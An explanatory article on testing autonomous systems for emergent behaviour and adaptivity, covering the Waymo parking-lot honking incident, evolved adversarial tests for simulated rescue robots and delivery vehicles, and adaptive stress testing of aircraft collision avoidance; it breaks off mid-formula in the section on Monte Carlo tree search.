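# Testing autonomous systems for emergent behaviour and measuring how they adapt

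## What emergent behaviour and adaptivity mean in a test

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides how to reach a goal set by people, with little human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, rescue robots and groups of software agents. Engineers test these systems in simulation, on closed tracks and in the field. Testing is difficult because the systems can behave in ways nobody designed, especially when many of them share a space, and because they can change what they do when conditions change. Engineers call the undesigned behaviour emergent behaviour. Adaptivity is the degree to which a system's changes protect its performance. Both terms have several meanings, so a test result is hard to interpret until the tester has chosen a definition of each.

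A minor incident in San Francisco illustrates these terms. In late July 2024 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began parking its driverless cars in a lot in the South of Market neighbourhood. Every night at about 2am dozens of cars tried to leave at once, blocked one another and honked, then honked again when they returned at around 4am, according to The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024). Waymo had recently added a function that sounds the horn when another car reverses too close. A spokesperson said the company had not expected this to happen so often, Just Auto reported. Waymo told NBC Bay Area that the software also did not recognise the neighbouring car as another Waymo, so it honked as it would at a human driver. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the outcome as chain reactions. After a first patch, cars were still honking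 at 4am on a later Saturday, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. A further update stopped the honking.

These accounts are consistent, though they rely on Waymo's statements and on what neighbours saw. The Star reports that even after the fix, one of the cars could back up when it detected another Waymo nearby. This may explain the chain, because if the cars did the same in August, one car backing up would have set off the horn of the car behind it.

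*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as autonomous if people tell it what to achieve and it works out how, in surroundings they cannot fully predict. A Waymo car is autonomous in this sense. A robot in an assembly plant may also work alone, but the paper calls such a robot automated because its owners control the conditions so strictly that engineers can predict all its decisions.

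The parking lot was also a scenario, meaning the starting state, surroundings, other actors and events that a test presents to a system. This scenario had a crowded lot, a fleet of identical cars and a departure at 2am. A trial is one run of a system in one scenario, with its random choices fixed or recorded. Simulators generate those choices from a random seed, a number that determines all of them, so anyone with the seed and the same software can repeat the run exactly. The San Francisco nights were not trials because nobody fixed or recorded the random choices. Waymo could have run trials of the same scenario by rebuilding the lot in a simulator.

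### Three senses of "emergent"

From here on, emergent behaviour means behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction among its parts, or between the system and its surroundings, and that nobody specified for any part. The horn rule applied to each car individually, but the nightly honking arose from the fleet, and Waymo never intended it. Everyday use of the word is looser. Engineers may mean that nobody specified the behaviour, that it surprised observers, or that nobody could have derived it from the parts taken separately, and each of these claims needs its own test.

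To show that behaviour was unspecified, a tester needs the specification and a record of what the system did. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, give the example of a delivery vehicle that repeats its path so precisely that it wears a track in the grass. No requirement mentioned the grass, but once someone noticed the track, the engineers could add one, such as randomising the route. Harel and colleagues want software that would extract such patterns from event logs or video and flag any that the specification does not require, forbid or allow. They doubt that anyone can build it yet, because automatic detection of the unexpected "would appear to be impossible" without an adequate specification of the unexpected. For now, this kind of test relies on people watching simulations.

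Surprise depends on the observer. The second night of honking surprised the neighbours less than the first, although the cars behaved the same way. A tester who wants to report surprise therefore has to record the designers' predictions before the trial, then present scenarios varied enough that those predictions could fail. Moylan (2020), in *Never feed it after midnight*, a simulation-industry conference paper, reserves the label "strong emergence" for behaviour that nobody expects or observes until a simulation, a test or ordinary operation brings it out.

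Whether a behaviour follows from the parts taken separately depends on the system's structure, not on whether engineers expect it. In Moylan's example, every traffic engineer expects traffic jams, yet nobody can predict one from the characteristics of single vehicles. Testers can check for such behaviour by removing the interaction between the parts and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. They can run each part alone, or build a null model, a version of the system or the data without the effect in question, to see what chance alone would produce. A formal criterion, synergy, is met when several parts jointly carry information about an outcome that none carries alone. The section on a group guessing game covers this criterion.

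The honking was clearly not specified, and the company said it was unexpected. The case that it could not have been derived in advance is weaker. A lone car in an empty lot has nothing to honk at, so the honking required interaction, but an engineer who knew the horn rule and the lot's layout might have predicted it on paper. A simulation could measure the group effect by plotting honks per car with one, two and then forty cars in the lot. A null model could replace the neighbours with cars that never reverse. Neither experiment would show whether anyone should have expected the honking.

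### Why scripted tests and component tests miss interaction

Emergent behaviour can appear even when every component works. Moylan sees a gap in established testing between component tests, which examine parts before integration, and demonstrations of the integrated system, which lack the depth to find unintended behaviour. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with faults and malfunctions, so it does not cover unintended behaviour that arises when a part, such as a horn, works as designed.

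A scripted test of the horn would probably have passed as well. In such a test, a car reverses towards a stationary Waymo and the tester checks that the horn sounds. The script fixes what the reversing car does, so that car cannot react. In the lot, the other car ran the same software and reacted to its own neighbours. Moylan argues that differences between human drivers dampen collective effects, while identical systems in a fleet respond identically and share any flaw.

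More mileage alone does not make a test thorough. Moylan cites a RAND Corporation estimate that driverless cars would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence and a precision of 20%. Even that distance would not show how the cars handle city traffic if they drove it on race tracks and straight highways. Harel and colleagues also consider miles driven and the share of code exercised insufficient measures of thoroughness. They want at least a count of the states that the system and its surroundings have passed through, but consider even that too little, since a small factory vehicle can meet every delivery target and still startle or splash a pedestrian or get tangled in loose fabric.

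One remedy is to simulate the surroundings as fully as the system. Moylan describes OmniCAV, a British project that modelled a 32 km loop of Oxfordshire roads and added simulated road users that could interact with the car under test. Tests of robot swarms also need to model the surroundings. *AERoS* (2023), a process for assuring the emergent behaviour of swarms, includes a test case in which too many boxes in a hazardous environment become an obstacle.

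Another remedy is to keep the component tests and connect them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a planetary rover with four subsystems. Engineers verify each subsystem by a method that suits it, then link the subsystems through stated assumptions and guarantees. This method can only check assumptions that somebody has written down. Waymo's horn appears to have depended on an unwritten assumption that the other car had a driver who would hear it.

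Producing emergent behaviour in a test does not explain it. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) compare the difficulty of explaining it to working out which players, and which of their actions, win or lose matches for a football team.

### Adaptivity from outside and from inside

Adaptivity is the degree to which a system keeps or regains its performance by changing its behaviour when conditions change. This definition combines two claims, one about results and one about what happened in the system, and either can be true without the other. *Reconciling White-Box and Black-Box Perspectives on Behavioral Self-adaptation* (Bruni, Corradini and colleagues, 2015) treats them as two perspectives.

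The black-box perspective looks only at results. A requirements engineer lists triples (η, ν, γ), where η is an environment, γ is a goal, and ν describes how the system connects with the environment, for instance how much poor light degrades its camera. The list is an adaptation domain, A. A system S adapts to A if it reaches the goal in every case:

S ⊗ η ⊗ ν ⊨ γ for every (η, ν, γ) in A

The sign ⊗ means "combined with" and ⊨ means "satisfies".

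The white-box perspective defines adaptation by the system's mechanism. The system's engineer marks some of its data as control data, such as a robot's current operating mode. A step that changes control data is an adaptation, and a run with at least one such step is adaptive.

Suppose a rescue robot has to drag victims to safety in several environments, using a controller designed to switch modes to suit each one. It succeeds in all of them and looks adaptive to an outside observer, but its logs record no mode changes, so internally it did not adapt. Bruni and colleagues call a system coherently adaptive only if, when it adapts to the domain, every triple in the domain has at least one run that contains an adaptation step. This robot fails that check, so its designers could remove the switching software to save computation and battery.

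Another of their examples suggests that the black-box view credits robots with too much adaptivity. A robot that can lift 20 kg cannot carry an 80 kg victim on Earth, but it could on the Moon, where the victim would weigh about as much as 13 kg does here. The robot meets its goal in the new environment without changing, so by the definition above it succeeds without adaptivity. Conversely, the same robot on Earth might run through all its modes without moving the victim, and a count of mode switches would still show plenty of adaptation.

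White-box results also have a weakness, because the choice of control data is arbitrary, as Bruni and colleagues acknowledge. In *Designing adaptive systems using teleo-reactive agents*, Smith, Sanders and Winter go further and call changing behaviour illusory, because at a suitable level of abstraction a program that adapts or learns is a machine moving from one state to another. A tester who wants to count adaptations should therefore declare the control data before the trial.

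Smith and colleagues propose a measure of adaptivity that avoids this problem. They define a set of legitimate states, in which the system and its environment are as intended. An outside event, such as the failure of one agent in a group, pushes the system out of that set. The system is adaptive to that event if it is guaranteed to return in a finite number of actions, provided the event does not recur. The number of actions measures how well it adapts. Systems can be compared this way only if they are described at the same level of detail, because "return to base" may be a single action in one model and a hundred in another.

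Rankings of adaptivity can also be incomplete. Bruni and colleagues consider one system at least as adaptive to a domain as another if it meets every requirement there that the other meets. A two-legged robot can climb stairs but sinks in a marsh, while a tracked robot can cross the marsh but may fail on the stairs. In a domain that contains both, neither robot therefore ranks above the other. Giving each robot a single score requires weighting stairs against marshes, and the trial report should state those weights.

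### How researchers frame the verification problem

Leahy and colleagues, writing for a working group of the international engineers' association IEEE, define verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Autonomous systems encounter too many situations to test them all, so engineers also check models of the system and its surroundings, but these models leave out anything their makers do not know about. Leahy and colleagues add that the right action often depends on legal, ethical and social circumstances that sensors cannot detect. They also show that observed accident rates are not enough on their own to verify a system, because confirming a rate below one accident per million hours of driving would require a company to put unverified cars on the road for long enough to collect the data. They mostly propose a research programme, ordered by how soon usable solutions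 might come, and do not prescribe a test for emergence.

They also leave validation out of scope, which means they don't check that a system behaves appropriately where people use it. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive spacecraft, treats validation as the more important of the two for systems whose behaviour arises from interaction. The Waymo episode supports that view because, as far as public accounts show, the horn worked as designed.

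Signe Redfield, a co-author of the IEEE paper, gives the example of a robot lifting a cup. Engineers have to find out whether the robot can lift a cup, then which cup it chooses, and whether lifting cups was the right job for it. Her slides, *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems* (Redfield, 2019), report that researchers had identified 26 verification challenges by 2014 and were adding new ones faster than they solved the old. Several directly concern the measurement of trials: how a tester can know that a model has captured all the emergent behaviours, what metric allows a comparison of two solutions, and how far results from a finite sample generalise.

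### What makes two trials comparable

Two results are comparable only if the scenarios came from the same distribution, meaning the same range of conditions in the same proportions. Bruni and colleagues extend their rescue example with hunters who try to stop the robots on three routes. If hunters and robots are about equal in number, the robots can complete a good share of their missions. If there are three times as many hunters as robots, the hunters can put a third of their number on each route and stop every mission, even though the robots' software is the same.

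The example also shows the use of a baseline, a reference result for scoring a trial. With one robot and one hunter, the hunter always catches the robot if both choose the same route. The safest of the three routes does no damage, but toxic waste disables the robot 10% of the time on the second and 20% of the time on the third. A robot that always takes the safest route never gets through once the hunter has learnt its habit. The robot does best by taking the routes about 30%, 33% and 37% of the time, in order of increasing danger. It then succeeds in about 60% of missions wherever the hunter waits. A measured success rate of 55% against a competent hunter is therefore close to the best possible, though it would look mediocre without the baseline.

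Recorded seeds let another team rerun a trial and let two systems face the same initial traffic, weather and faults. The seed is not enough for a system that learns, because its response to the same input can change over time. Tate, Grier and colleagues raise this difficulty with traditional comprehensive testing in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. The record of a trial therefore also has to include what the system had already learnt when the run began.

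The result of a single run may be luck, so testers need to repeat runs and report the spread of results as well as the average. If one robot succeeds in eight runs out of ten and another in six, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 49% to 94% and 31% to 83%, so the trial doesn't show which robot is better. An emergent behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten runs, and a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred. Testers often use an algorithm to pick the scenarios most likely to cause trouble. This finds failures sooner, but the share of failing runs then depends on which scenarios the algorithm picked and no longer estimates how often the system would fail in use.

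## Evolved tests for simulated rescue robots and delivery vehicles

In search-based testing, an algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next test scenario. One common form, evolutionary search, starts with random scenarios, scores each by how close the system came to a behaviour the tester is looking for, and builds new scenarios from the best ones. Searches can favour likely failures or novel behaviour. The searches in this section require the tester to name the unwanted behaviour in advance, or at least to supply a number that tracks it.

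Kidney and Denzinger's *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (2006) applies evolutionary search to multi-agent systems (MAS). The search evolves the behaviour of the other agents that the system meets and does not change the terrain.

### Evolving the other agents

The method sorts the agents in a scenario into three groups. Tested agents are the system under test. Tester agents are controlled by the search and stand in for whatever the system would normally deal with, such as users, team-mates or other machines. Bystanders also interact with the system, but the search does not control them. In the Waymo lot, an engineer could have treated one car as the tested agent, its neighbours as tester agents and a passing delivery van as a bystander.

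A tester agent's plan is a list of actions, one per time step, such as "move north, move north, dig, wait". During a run, the agent follows the list whatever happens around it, like a car in a scripted test. Between runs, the search rewrites the plans in response to what the tested agents did. Each candidate in the search contains a plan for every tester agent, so the search evolves whole teams, and the testers can coordinate without exchanging messages.

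To score a candidate, the search runs the candidate's plans and checks the simulation after every step for a condition set by the human tester, for instance that two robots block each other. If the run meets the condition, the candidate's fitness is the number of the step at which this happened. Otherwise, the fitness is the sum of estimates, one for each step, of how far the run was from meeting the condition. Lower fitness is better in both cases. Scoring every step lets the search use information from runs that only came close to a failure. If the simulation involves chance, the search runs the same plans several times and adds up the results.

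Crossover and mutation produce new candidates. Crossover takes two parents, picks a time step at random and joins the early part of one parent's plans to the late part of the other's. If the parents' plans are *abcdef* and *uvwxyz* and the cut falls after the third action, the child's plan is *abcxyz*. The cut falls at the same step for every tester agent in the team, which preserves the team's coordination up to that step. Mutation picks a step and changes what every tester agent does at that step.

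Kidney and Denzinger also wrote targeted versions of both operators. These find the first step at which the distance from the condition jumps by more than a set amount, because something happened there that spoiled the attempt, and change actions shortly before it. For example, if the testers are trying to keep a robot from rescuing anyone and it rescues somebody in round 23, targeted mutation would change what the testers did in round 22.

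### Two student robots and two evolved strangers

The experiment used ARES 2, a teaching simulator in which robots search a city for earthquake survivors. The city is a grid, and each square holds a stack of rubble and survivors. Some rubble gives way only if two, three or four robots dig on the same square in the same round. Robots from different teams can dig together, and every team that takes part in a rescue gets the points for it. Kidney and Denzinger tested two robots that students had programmed for a course assignment. The instructors evolved the other team because students could tune their robots to any fixed partner.

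Two student robots and two tester robots shared each world for 50 rounds. Each robot had one second per round to compute its move, so a run took about 200 seconds. Because runs were this slow, the search was limited to a population of 7 over 10 generations, or roughly 70 candidates, and still took around five hours. To pick each parent, the search drew three candidates at random and kept the fittest.

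Kidney and Denzinger ran two searches in each world because they were not looking for one particular failure. The helpful search rewarded testers for staying close to the student robots and for raising the students' points. The hostile search added the students' points so far to a running total after every round and tried to keep that total low. A survivor rescued in round 10 therefore adds 41 to the total and one rescued in round 50 adds 1, so the hostile search favours delaying rescues as well as preventing them.

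| World | With hostile testers | Student team alone | With helpful testers | With a copy of itself (better team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spec1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Spec2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Spec3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Rand1 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Rand2 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| Rand3 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 11 |

The three "Spec" worlds are small layouts designed by hand, and the "Rand" worlds are random. The layouts of Spec1 and Spec3 show how many survivors two robots can rescue on their own, a baseline that the table leaves out. In Spec3, two of the nine survivors are in the open, six are under rubble that takes two robots, and one is under rubble that takes three. Two robots can therefore rescue at most eight, and the student team rescued eight on its own and all nine with helpful testers. In Spec1, two robots can reach six of the eight survivors, and the team rescued all six. By the usual standard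 of a solo run, the team was perfect in both worlds, but with hostile testers it scored 2 and 1.

A low score doesn't prove a fault, since hostile robots might reach the survivors first, so Kidney and Denzinger watched the runs. When a tester robot came near in Spec1 and Spec3, the student robots did not try to dig out survivors they could have freed alone. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they had the energy and time to rescue more people. In the other worlds, the student robots detected that no help was coming and planned without it.

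The solo runs serve as a control. The team worked perfectly with no strangers present, so the breakdown depended on interaction with them, and presumably no student had specified it. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) defines such emergent effects as misalignments between the true specification of the whole system and the agents' local approximation of it. The definition fits the rescue robots reasonably well. The assignment was to save survivors, but each robot had only local rules about when to dig and whom to dig with, and those rules seem to have failed near a robot that never helped. Kidney and Denzinger did not trace the fault to particular lines of the students' code.

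### What a range from best to worst is worth

Both ends of each range are results that a search happened to find, so more searching can only widen the range. The 1 in Spec3 is strong evidence that two strangers can reduce this team to a single rescue. The 10 in Rand3 is much weaker evidence, because the search tried 70 candidates and a 71st might have brought the team down to 5. Kidney and Denzinger suggest that the random worlds offered the students too many options to block them all. That is plausible, but a search of 70 candidates is also less likely to succeed in a larger world. The same two explanations apply to the 4 in Spec2, which is no worse than the team's solo result.

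The search evolved its testers to obstruct, so the range doesn't show how often the student robots would freeze in use. The search does give an instructor a demonstrated weakness and a recording of it. The copy of the student team revealed less. With the copy, the better of the two teams still had 6 points in Spec3, with no sign that its score would drop to 1.

Kidney and Denzinger report one result per world and direction, with no repeated searches and no measure of spread. Evolutionary search depends heavily on its random starting candidates, so a second search with another seed could well have given different numbers. They also don't report results for 70 purely random plans, the obvious baseline for testing their claim that evolution helps.

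Comparing two student teams would be harder still, because each would face testers evolved specifically against it. A higher worst score could mean that a team is more robust or that the search happened to miss its weaknesses. An instructor could reduce the problem by using the same number of candidate testers and several random seeds for every team, then running each team against the hostile testers evolved for the others.

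### Evolving orders for delivery vehicles

The same approach works when the tester controls events instead of agents. In *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2009) tested a simulated delivery service with two vehicles and a central depot on a 10 by 10 grid. Their search evolved the orders, each of which has a pickup point, a delivery point and a time when the vehicles receive it. Mutation can change any of the three.

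The vehicles coordinate without a dispatcher, using simulated scents modelled on the chemical signals of animals and plants. When an order comes in, its pickup point gives off a scent that spreads across the grid and fades with time. A vehicle detects only the scents that have reached its own square. It picks the order that looks most useful and heads for it, leaving a short-lived trail that signals to nearby vehicles that one is already on the way. Once a vehicle has collected the load, the pickup point gives off a different scent that cancels the request. The scheme tolerates breakdowns and new orders, but each vehicle has only local information, so the service may involve a lot of unnecessary driving.

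To search for waste, Hudson and colleagues needed a score for it. The distance driven will not do on its own, because ten orders take more driving than two even when the vehicles do everything right. They therefore compared the distance driven, C, with the shortest distance that would have served the same orders, B. The difference C − B is the wasted distance, and dividing it by B makes long and short order lists comparable:

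fitness = (C − B) / B

A perfect run scores 0. If the vehicles drive 30 units where 20 would have been enough, the score is 10/20 = 0.5, or 50% waste. Here the search looks for high scores. The formula equals C/B − 1, but the published tables give C/B, so a score of 0.5 appears there as 1.5.

In the worst case for four orders, the vehicles drove 76.2 units, about five times the 15.3 units the best plan needed. The fitness, which is the excess distance divided by the best plan's distance, is 60.9/15.3, or about 4.0. Vehicle 1 delivered the first order and set out for the next, but turned back because vehicle 2 had claimed it. It had almost reached the depot when the third order came in. Vehicle 2 later made a similar wasted trip. In the best plan, vehicle 1 serves all four orders in a single loop and vehicle 2 makes no trips.

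That loop takes the orders in reverse, from the last announced to the first. Its first order isn't announced until time 93, so only someone who knew the future would plan this route. Hudson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the inability to look ahead as the basic problem with dynamic tasks. Their score therefore combines losses from poor coordination, which an engineer could fix, with unavoidable losses from lack of foresight. A second baseline, the best plan available to a dispatcher who knows only the orders announced so far, would separate the two.

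The results also depend on measuring plans by distance alone. This ignores waiting time, so a plan that leaves the first customer waiting until time 93 counts as ideal. Hudson and colleagues chose distance partly because the vehicles had not been designed for it, which made bad behaviour more likely. They also suspect that their search is biased towards order lists that one big loop can serve. However, the reported waste could also be too low. Finding B exactly for every candidate would have taken years of computing, so they estimated it with a second evolutionary algorithm. If that algorithm missed the best plan, the true B is smaller than the estimate.

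### When adapting makes things worse

Another version of the delivery service learns. After each day's orders, the vehicles return to the depot and pass their logs to a program called the advisor. The advisor looks for orders that recur day after day and computes a good plan for them. If the vehicles did much worse than this plan, the advisor sends one of them an "ignore rule", for example that vehicle 1 should not respond to orders from point D after time 18. Another vehicle then takes that order, ideally the one that should have taken it originally.

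Such rules can fit past orders so closely that the service handles new orders worse than if it had never learnt anything. Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency Testing of Self-adapting Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, call this overadaptation. Revealing it takes two lists of orders, so the search evolves pairs made up of a setup list and a break list. The service runs the setup list repeatedly until it has adapted as far as it can, then runs the break list once. A copy of the service without the advisor also runs the break list, and the difference between their results on that list is the harm from having adapted.

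That difference alone turned out to be a poor guide for the search. Many early candidates triggered no adaptation at all, and in others the adapted service did nearly as well as possible. Hudson and colleagues therefore added two smaller terms:

fitness = [25 (A − U) + (A − B) + 5 (U′ − A′)] / B

Here A is the distance driven on the break list after adapting, U is the distance without the advisor, and B is the best known distance. U′ and A′ are the distances on the setup list without and with the advisor. Negative brackets count as zero. Suppose that B is 20, U is 30 and A is 60, and that adapting cut the setup distance from 50 to 35. The three terms are then 750, 40 and 75. The 750 for harm is by far the largest, and the 75 is credit for causing the service to adapt at all. A targeted mutation also helps by giving both lists an order with the same pickup point at nearly the same time, so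 that a rule learnt from the setup list takes effect on the break list.

One evolved pair of lists, with two orders in each, shows how the advisor can cause an unnecessary trip. The setup list contains a delivery from C to A at time 0 and one from D to F at time 18. A single vehicle should do both, so the advisor tells vehicle 1 to ignore orders from C and D around those times, and vehicle 2 makes the deliveries. The break list contains a delivery from B to C at time 9 and one from D to E at time 18. Without the advisor, vehicle 1 would have done both. Instead, it makes the delivery from B but ignores the order at D, because the advisor's rule matches orders by pickup point, load and time, not by destination. Vehicle 2 then has to drive out for that order.

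Hudson and colleagues ran five searches for each number of orders. In every generation the best 10% of candidates survived, crossover produced 30% and mutation 60%. They do not give the population size. The number of generations rose from 40 for two orders to 200 for ten in tests of the basic service, and from 35 to 175 in tests of the adaptive one. The table gives the average of the five searches, with the worst in brackets.

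| Orders | Basic service: distance ÷ best known distance | Adaptive service: distance after adapting ÷ distance without the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 (2.8) | 1.7 (1.9) |
| 4 | 3.4 (4.9) | 1.8 (1.9) |
| 6 | 3.4 (3.7) | 2.0 (2.1) |
| 8 | 3.6 (4.5) | 1.9 (2.1) |
| 10 | 3.6 (4.5) | 2.0 (2.0) |

The basic service drove about 3.5 times as far as a very good solution would have, except with two orders. Adapting to the wrong orders roughly doubled the distance. In the 2010 version, Hudson and colleagues conclude that adapting is potentially less inefficient than the basic service. That comparison is unreliable because the two columns use different baselines. A factor of 2 in the right-hand column means twice the distance the same vehicles drove before they adapted, and they may already have been driving farther than necessary. If they drove 1.5 times the best distance on the break list, the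 adapted service drove 3 times the best distance. A fair comparison would also measure the adapted service against the best known plan.

The authors point out that orders rarely change completely overnight in the work the advisor was built for. They also call the loss temporary because the advisor keeps learning, but the test ends after one pass through the break list, so it measures how large the loss is, not how long it lasts. Repeating the break list until the distance recovered would have measured both.

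### How much depends on the search

Running five searches per setting is better than running one, and it shows how unreliable a single search can be. For four orders, the average ratio was 3.4 and the worst was 4.9, so the other four searches must have averaged about 3.0. All five ran for the same number of generations, so most of them evidently got stuck on order lists that were bad but not nearly the worst. A tester who ran only one search would probably have reported a ratio near 3.

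Hudson and colleagues set the number of generations by running one trial search per setting and noting when improvement seemed to stop. This sensibly saves computer time, but a search that has stopped improving may not have found the worst case. They admit that their method, like all testing, cannot guarantee finding it. The five searches with ten orders took 8.6 hours for the basic service and 19.4 hours for the adaptive one.

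Later work makes it easier to judge whether evolution beats random testing. Hudson and Denzinger (2014), in *Risk management for self-adapting self-organizing emergent multi-agent systems performing dynamic task fulfillment*, tested an advisor that could also send vehicles to wait for orders it expected. On 100 random sets of four recurring orders, the advisor reduced driving by an average of about 25% of the best possible distance, though in the worst set it added 19%. They then ran five evolutionary searches for sets of four orders on which the advisor increased driving. In the sets found, the advice added 102%, 3%, 251%, 91% and 35% of the best possible distance.

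Four of the five searches therefore found more harm than any of the random tests, and the worst result was 13 times as bad. The fifth search found almost nothing. The comparison favours evolution, because each search ran for 100 generations with a population of 25 and so could try up to 2,500 sets of orders, while random testing tried only 100. With 2,500 tries, random testing would have found worse cases, though probably not as bad as those found by the four successful searches.

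### Later work

Denzinger's group has also applied evolved tests to computer-game opponents, harbour security policies and ad-hoc wireless networks (Denzinger, *Using learning of behavior to test multi-agent systems*). At Augsburg, where two of Hudson's co-authors worked, Eberhardinger, Ponsar and colleagues built a test system that adapts to the program it tests, which shares out computing resources in a data-processing cluster (*Adaptive Test Automation for Testing an Adaptive Hadoop Resource Manager*, 2018).

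In the delivery work, the tests became part of the tested system. *Dependable Risk-Aware Efficiency Improvement for Self-Organizing Emergent Systems* (Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues, 2011) addresses the danger posed by the advisor's own rules. In the 2014 version, the advisor simulates many likely future days with and without a proposed rule, and keeps the rule only if it reduces driving on average. When Hudson and Denzinger repeated the search for harmful sets of orders against this more careful advisor, they found none for which its advice increased the waste.

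The two-stage test still found cases where the careful advisor's rules increased waste. Over ten evolved pairs with four orders in each list, average waste on the break list rose from 66% without advice to 190% with those rules. An average over likely days is little guide to performance on a rare bad day, or on one that somebody has arranged. Hudson and Denzinger imagine a rival company that places a few well-timed orders to make a delivery firm look inefficient just before the firm is sold.

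They addressed this by letting the advisor run its own evolutionary searches. For each proposed rule, it searches for a day on which the rule would cause a large loss, and it rejects the rule if the loss exceeds a limit. In one example, the advisor had learnt six recurring orders, and one of its rules sent vehicle 1 to wait at point C whenever an order appeared at point A. The break list added two new orders, one of them from A. Vehicle 1 served the new order first and then drove to C as the rule required, although vehicle 2 had already been there. The delay disrupted everything that followed, and the vehicles drove 129 units instead of the 92 they would have driven without advice. With its own searches switched on, the advisor rejected this rule and kept three others. The distance on the break list fell to 90, and the vehicles kept most of the saving on ordinary days.

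Hudson and Denzinger list the pickup point, delivery point and time of all eight orders, along with a best known distance of 67, so another team could rebuild the grid and test a different delivery system on the same day's orders. This would fairly measure waste on that day, but it would not fairly rank the two systems, because the search selected a day on which the original system performed badly.

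The evidence for the remedy is thin so far. It comes from two examples, and in both Hudson and Denzinger set the limit just below a loss they already knew about. In the other example, with six orders in each list, waste on the break list still rose from 47% to 100%, compared with 138% when the advisor ran no searches. The checking took about 44 hours on a desktop computer because the advisor ran ten searches each time it assessed a set of rules. Hudson and Denzinger expect a company to run these checks weekly, monthly or even yearly, which would suit only a firm whose regular orders stay the same for that long.

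## Searching for likely failures in aircraft collision avoidance

The searches used to test rescue robots and delivery vehicles looked for the worst behaviour, however unlikely. In aviation, engineers also need to know which failures are most likely, because almost any safety system fails if a nearby pilot manoeuvres badly enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a search for likely failures and applied it to a prototype collision avoidance system for airliners.

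### Sensible advice that ends in a near-collision

Since 1993, US law has required planes with 30 or more passengers to carry the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), according to Aerospace America. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The units on two aircraft exchange messages so that they do not send both pilots in the same direction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X, to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts.

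Both systems only advise the pilot, who flies the plane. But in the simulations, every pilot obeys the first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after exactly three, so the software effectively controls the climb or descent. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the method, describes a simulated encounter in which two aircraft with TCAS approach almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issues its first instructions just as the aircraft cross in altitude, so obeying them reduces the vertical gap. TCAS then reverses the instructions, but the pilots' response is delayed, so the aircraft cross a second time before the reversal takes effect. Obeying the reversal makes them cross a third time, and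 they nearly collide 40 seconds into the encounter.

Every instruction was a reasonable response to the positions TCAS had estimated. The repeated crossing counts as emergent behaviour because nobody specified it for any single part of the system. It came from the interaction of the two aircraft, their instructions and the pilots' delays.

Three aircraft can fail in another way, because the units coordinate in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. If all three receive conflicting messages, they all hold the same vertical rate and keep flying towards one another. A test with two aircraft cannot reveal this deadlock. The behaviour is emergent, but the ACAS X developers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew of it.

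### Rewarding failures that are likely

Adaptive stress testing treats the simulator as a black box. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program from the FAA, so they could not see its internal state. They simulated the sensors, pilots and aircraft around it in one-second steps. The tester acts on the simulation through disturbances, meaning anything random in the system's surroundings. Here, the disturbances are the pilots' own changes of speed, climb and turn, except that a pilot obeying an instruction climbs or descends as told. A statistical model built from US radar data gives the probability of each change.

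A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, chooses the disturbances. It receives a reward R at each step:

R = log p(x | s) while the encounter continues

R = R_E if the encounter ends in a near-collision

R = −d if the encounter ends without one

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. R_E is a constant, generally 0 according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). The formula uses logarithms because the program adds up its rewards, whereas the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Adding the logarithms of those probabilities gives the logarithm of their product.

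The term −d guides the search before it has found any failure, as the distance estimates do in the rescue-robot tests. Lee and colleagues' first version of the formula gave every path without a near-collision a reward of minus infinity, so the search was largely random.

Suppose an encounter lasts three steps, and at each step the other pilot holds altitude with probability 0.90, climbs gently with probability 0.09 or climbs steeply with probability 0.01. Three of the possible paths might turn out as follows, with R_E set to 0 and natural logarithms:

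| Path | Pilot's actions | Probability | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hold, hold, steep climb | 0.0081 | near-collision | −4.8 |
| B | gentle climb three times | 0.0007 | near-collision | −7.2 |
| C | hold three times | 0.729 | misses by 600 feet | −600.3 |

Path C is by far the most probable but scores worst because it ends in a wide miss. Paths A and B both end in failure, so their scores differ only because of their probabilities. The search returns A because one steep climb is about 11 times as probable as three gentle ones in a row.

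### Searching a tree of random seeds

Real encounters have too many possible paths to list, so Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play the board game Go. Each move in this search is a random seed, which the simulator uses to draw the pilots' actions for the next second. The search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the start, even though it cannot access ACAS X's internal state.

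Each iteration follows a branch of the seeds tried so far. At each point, the search picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

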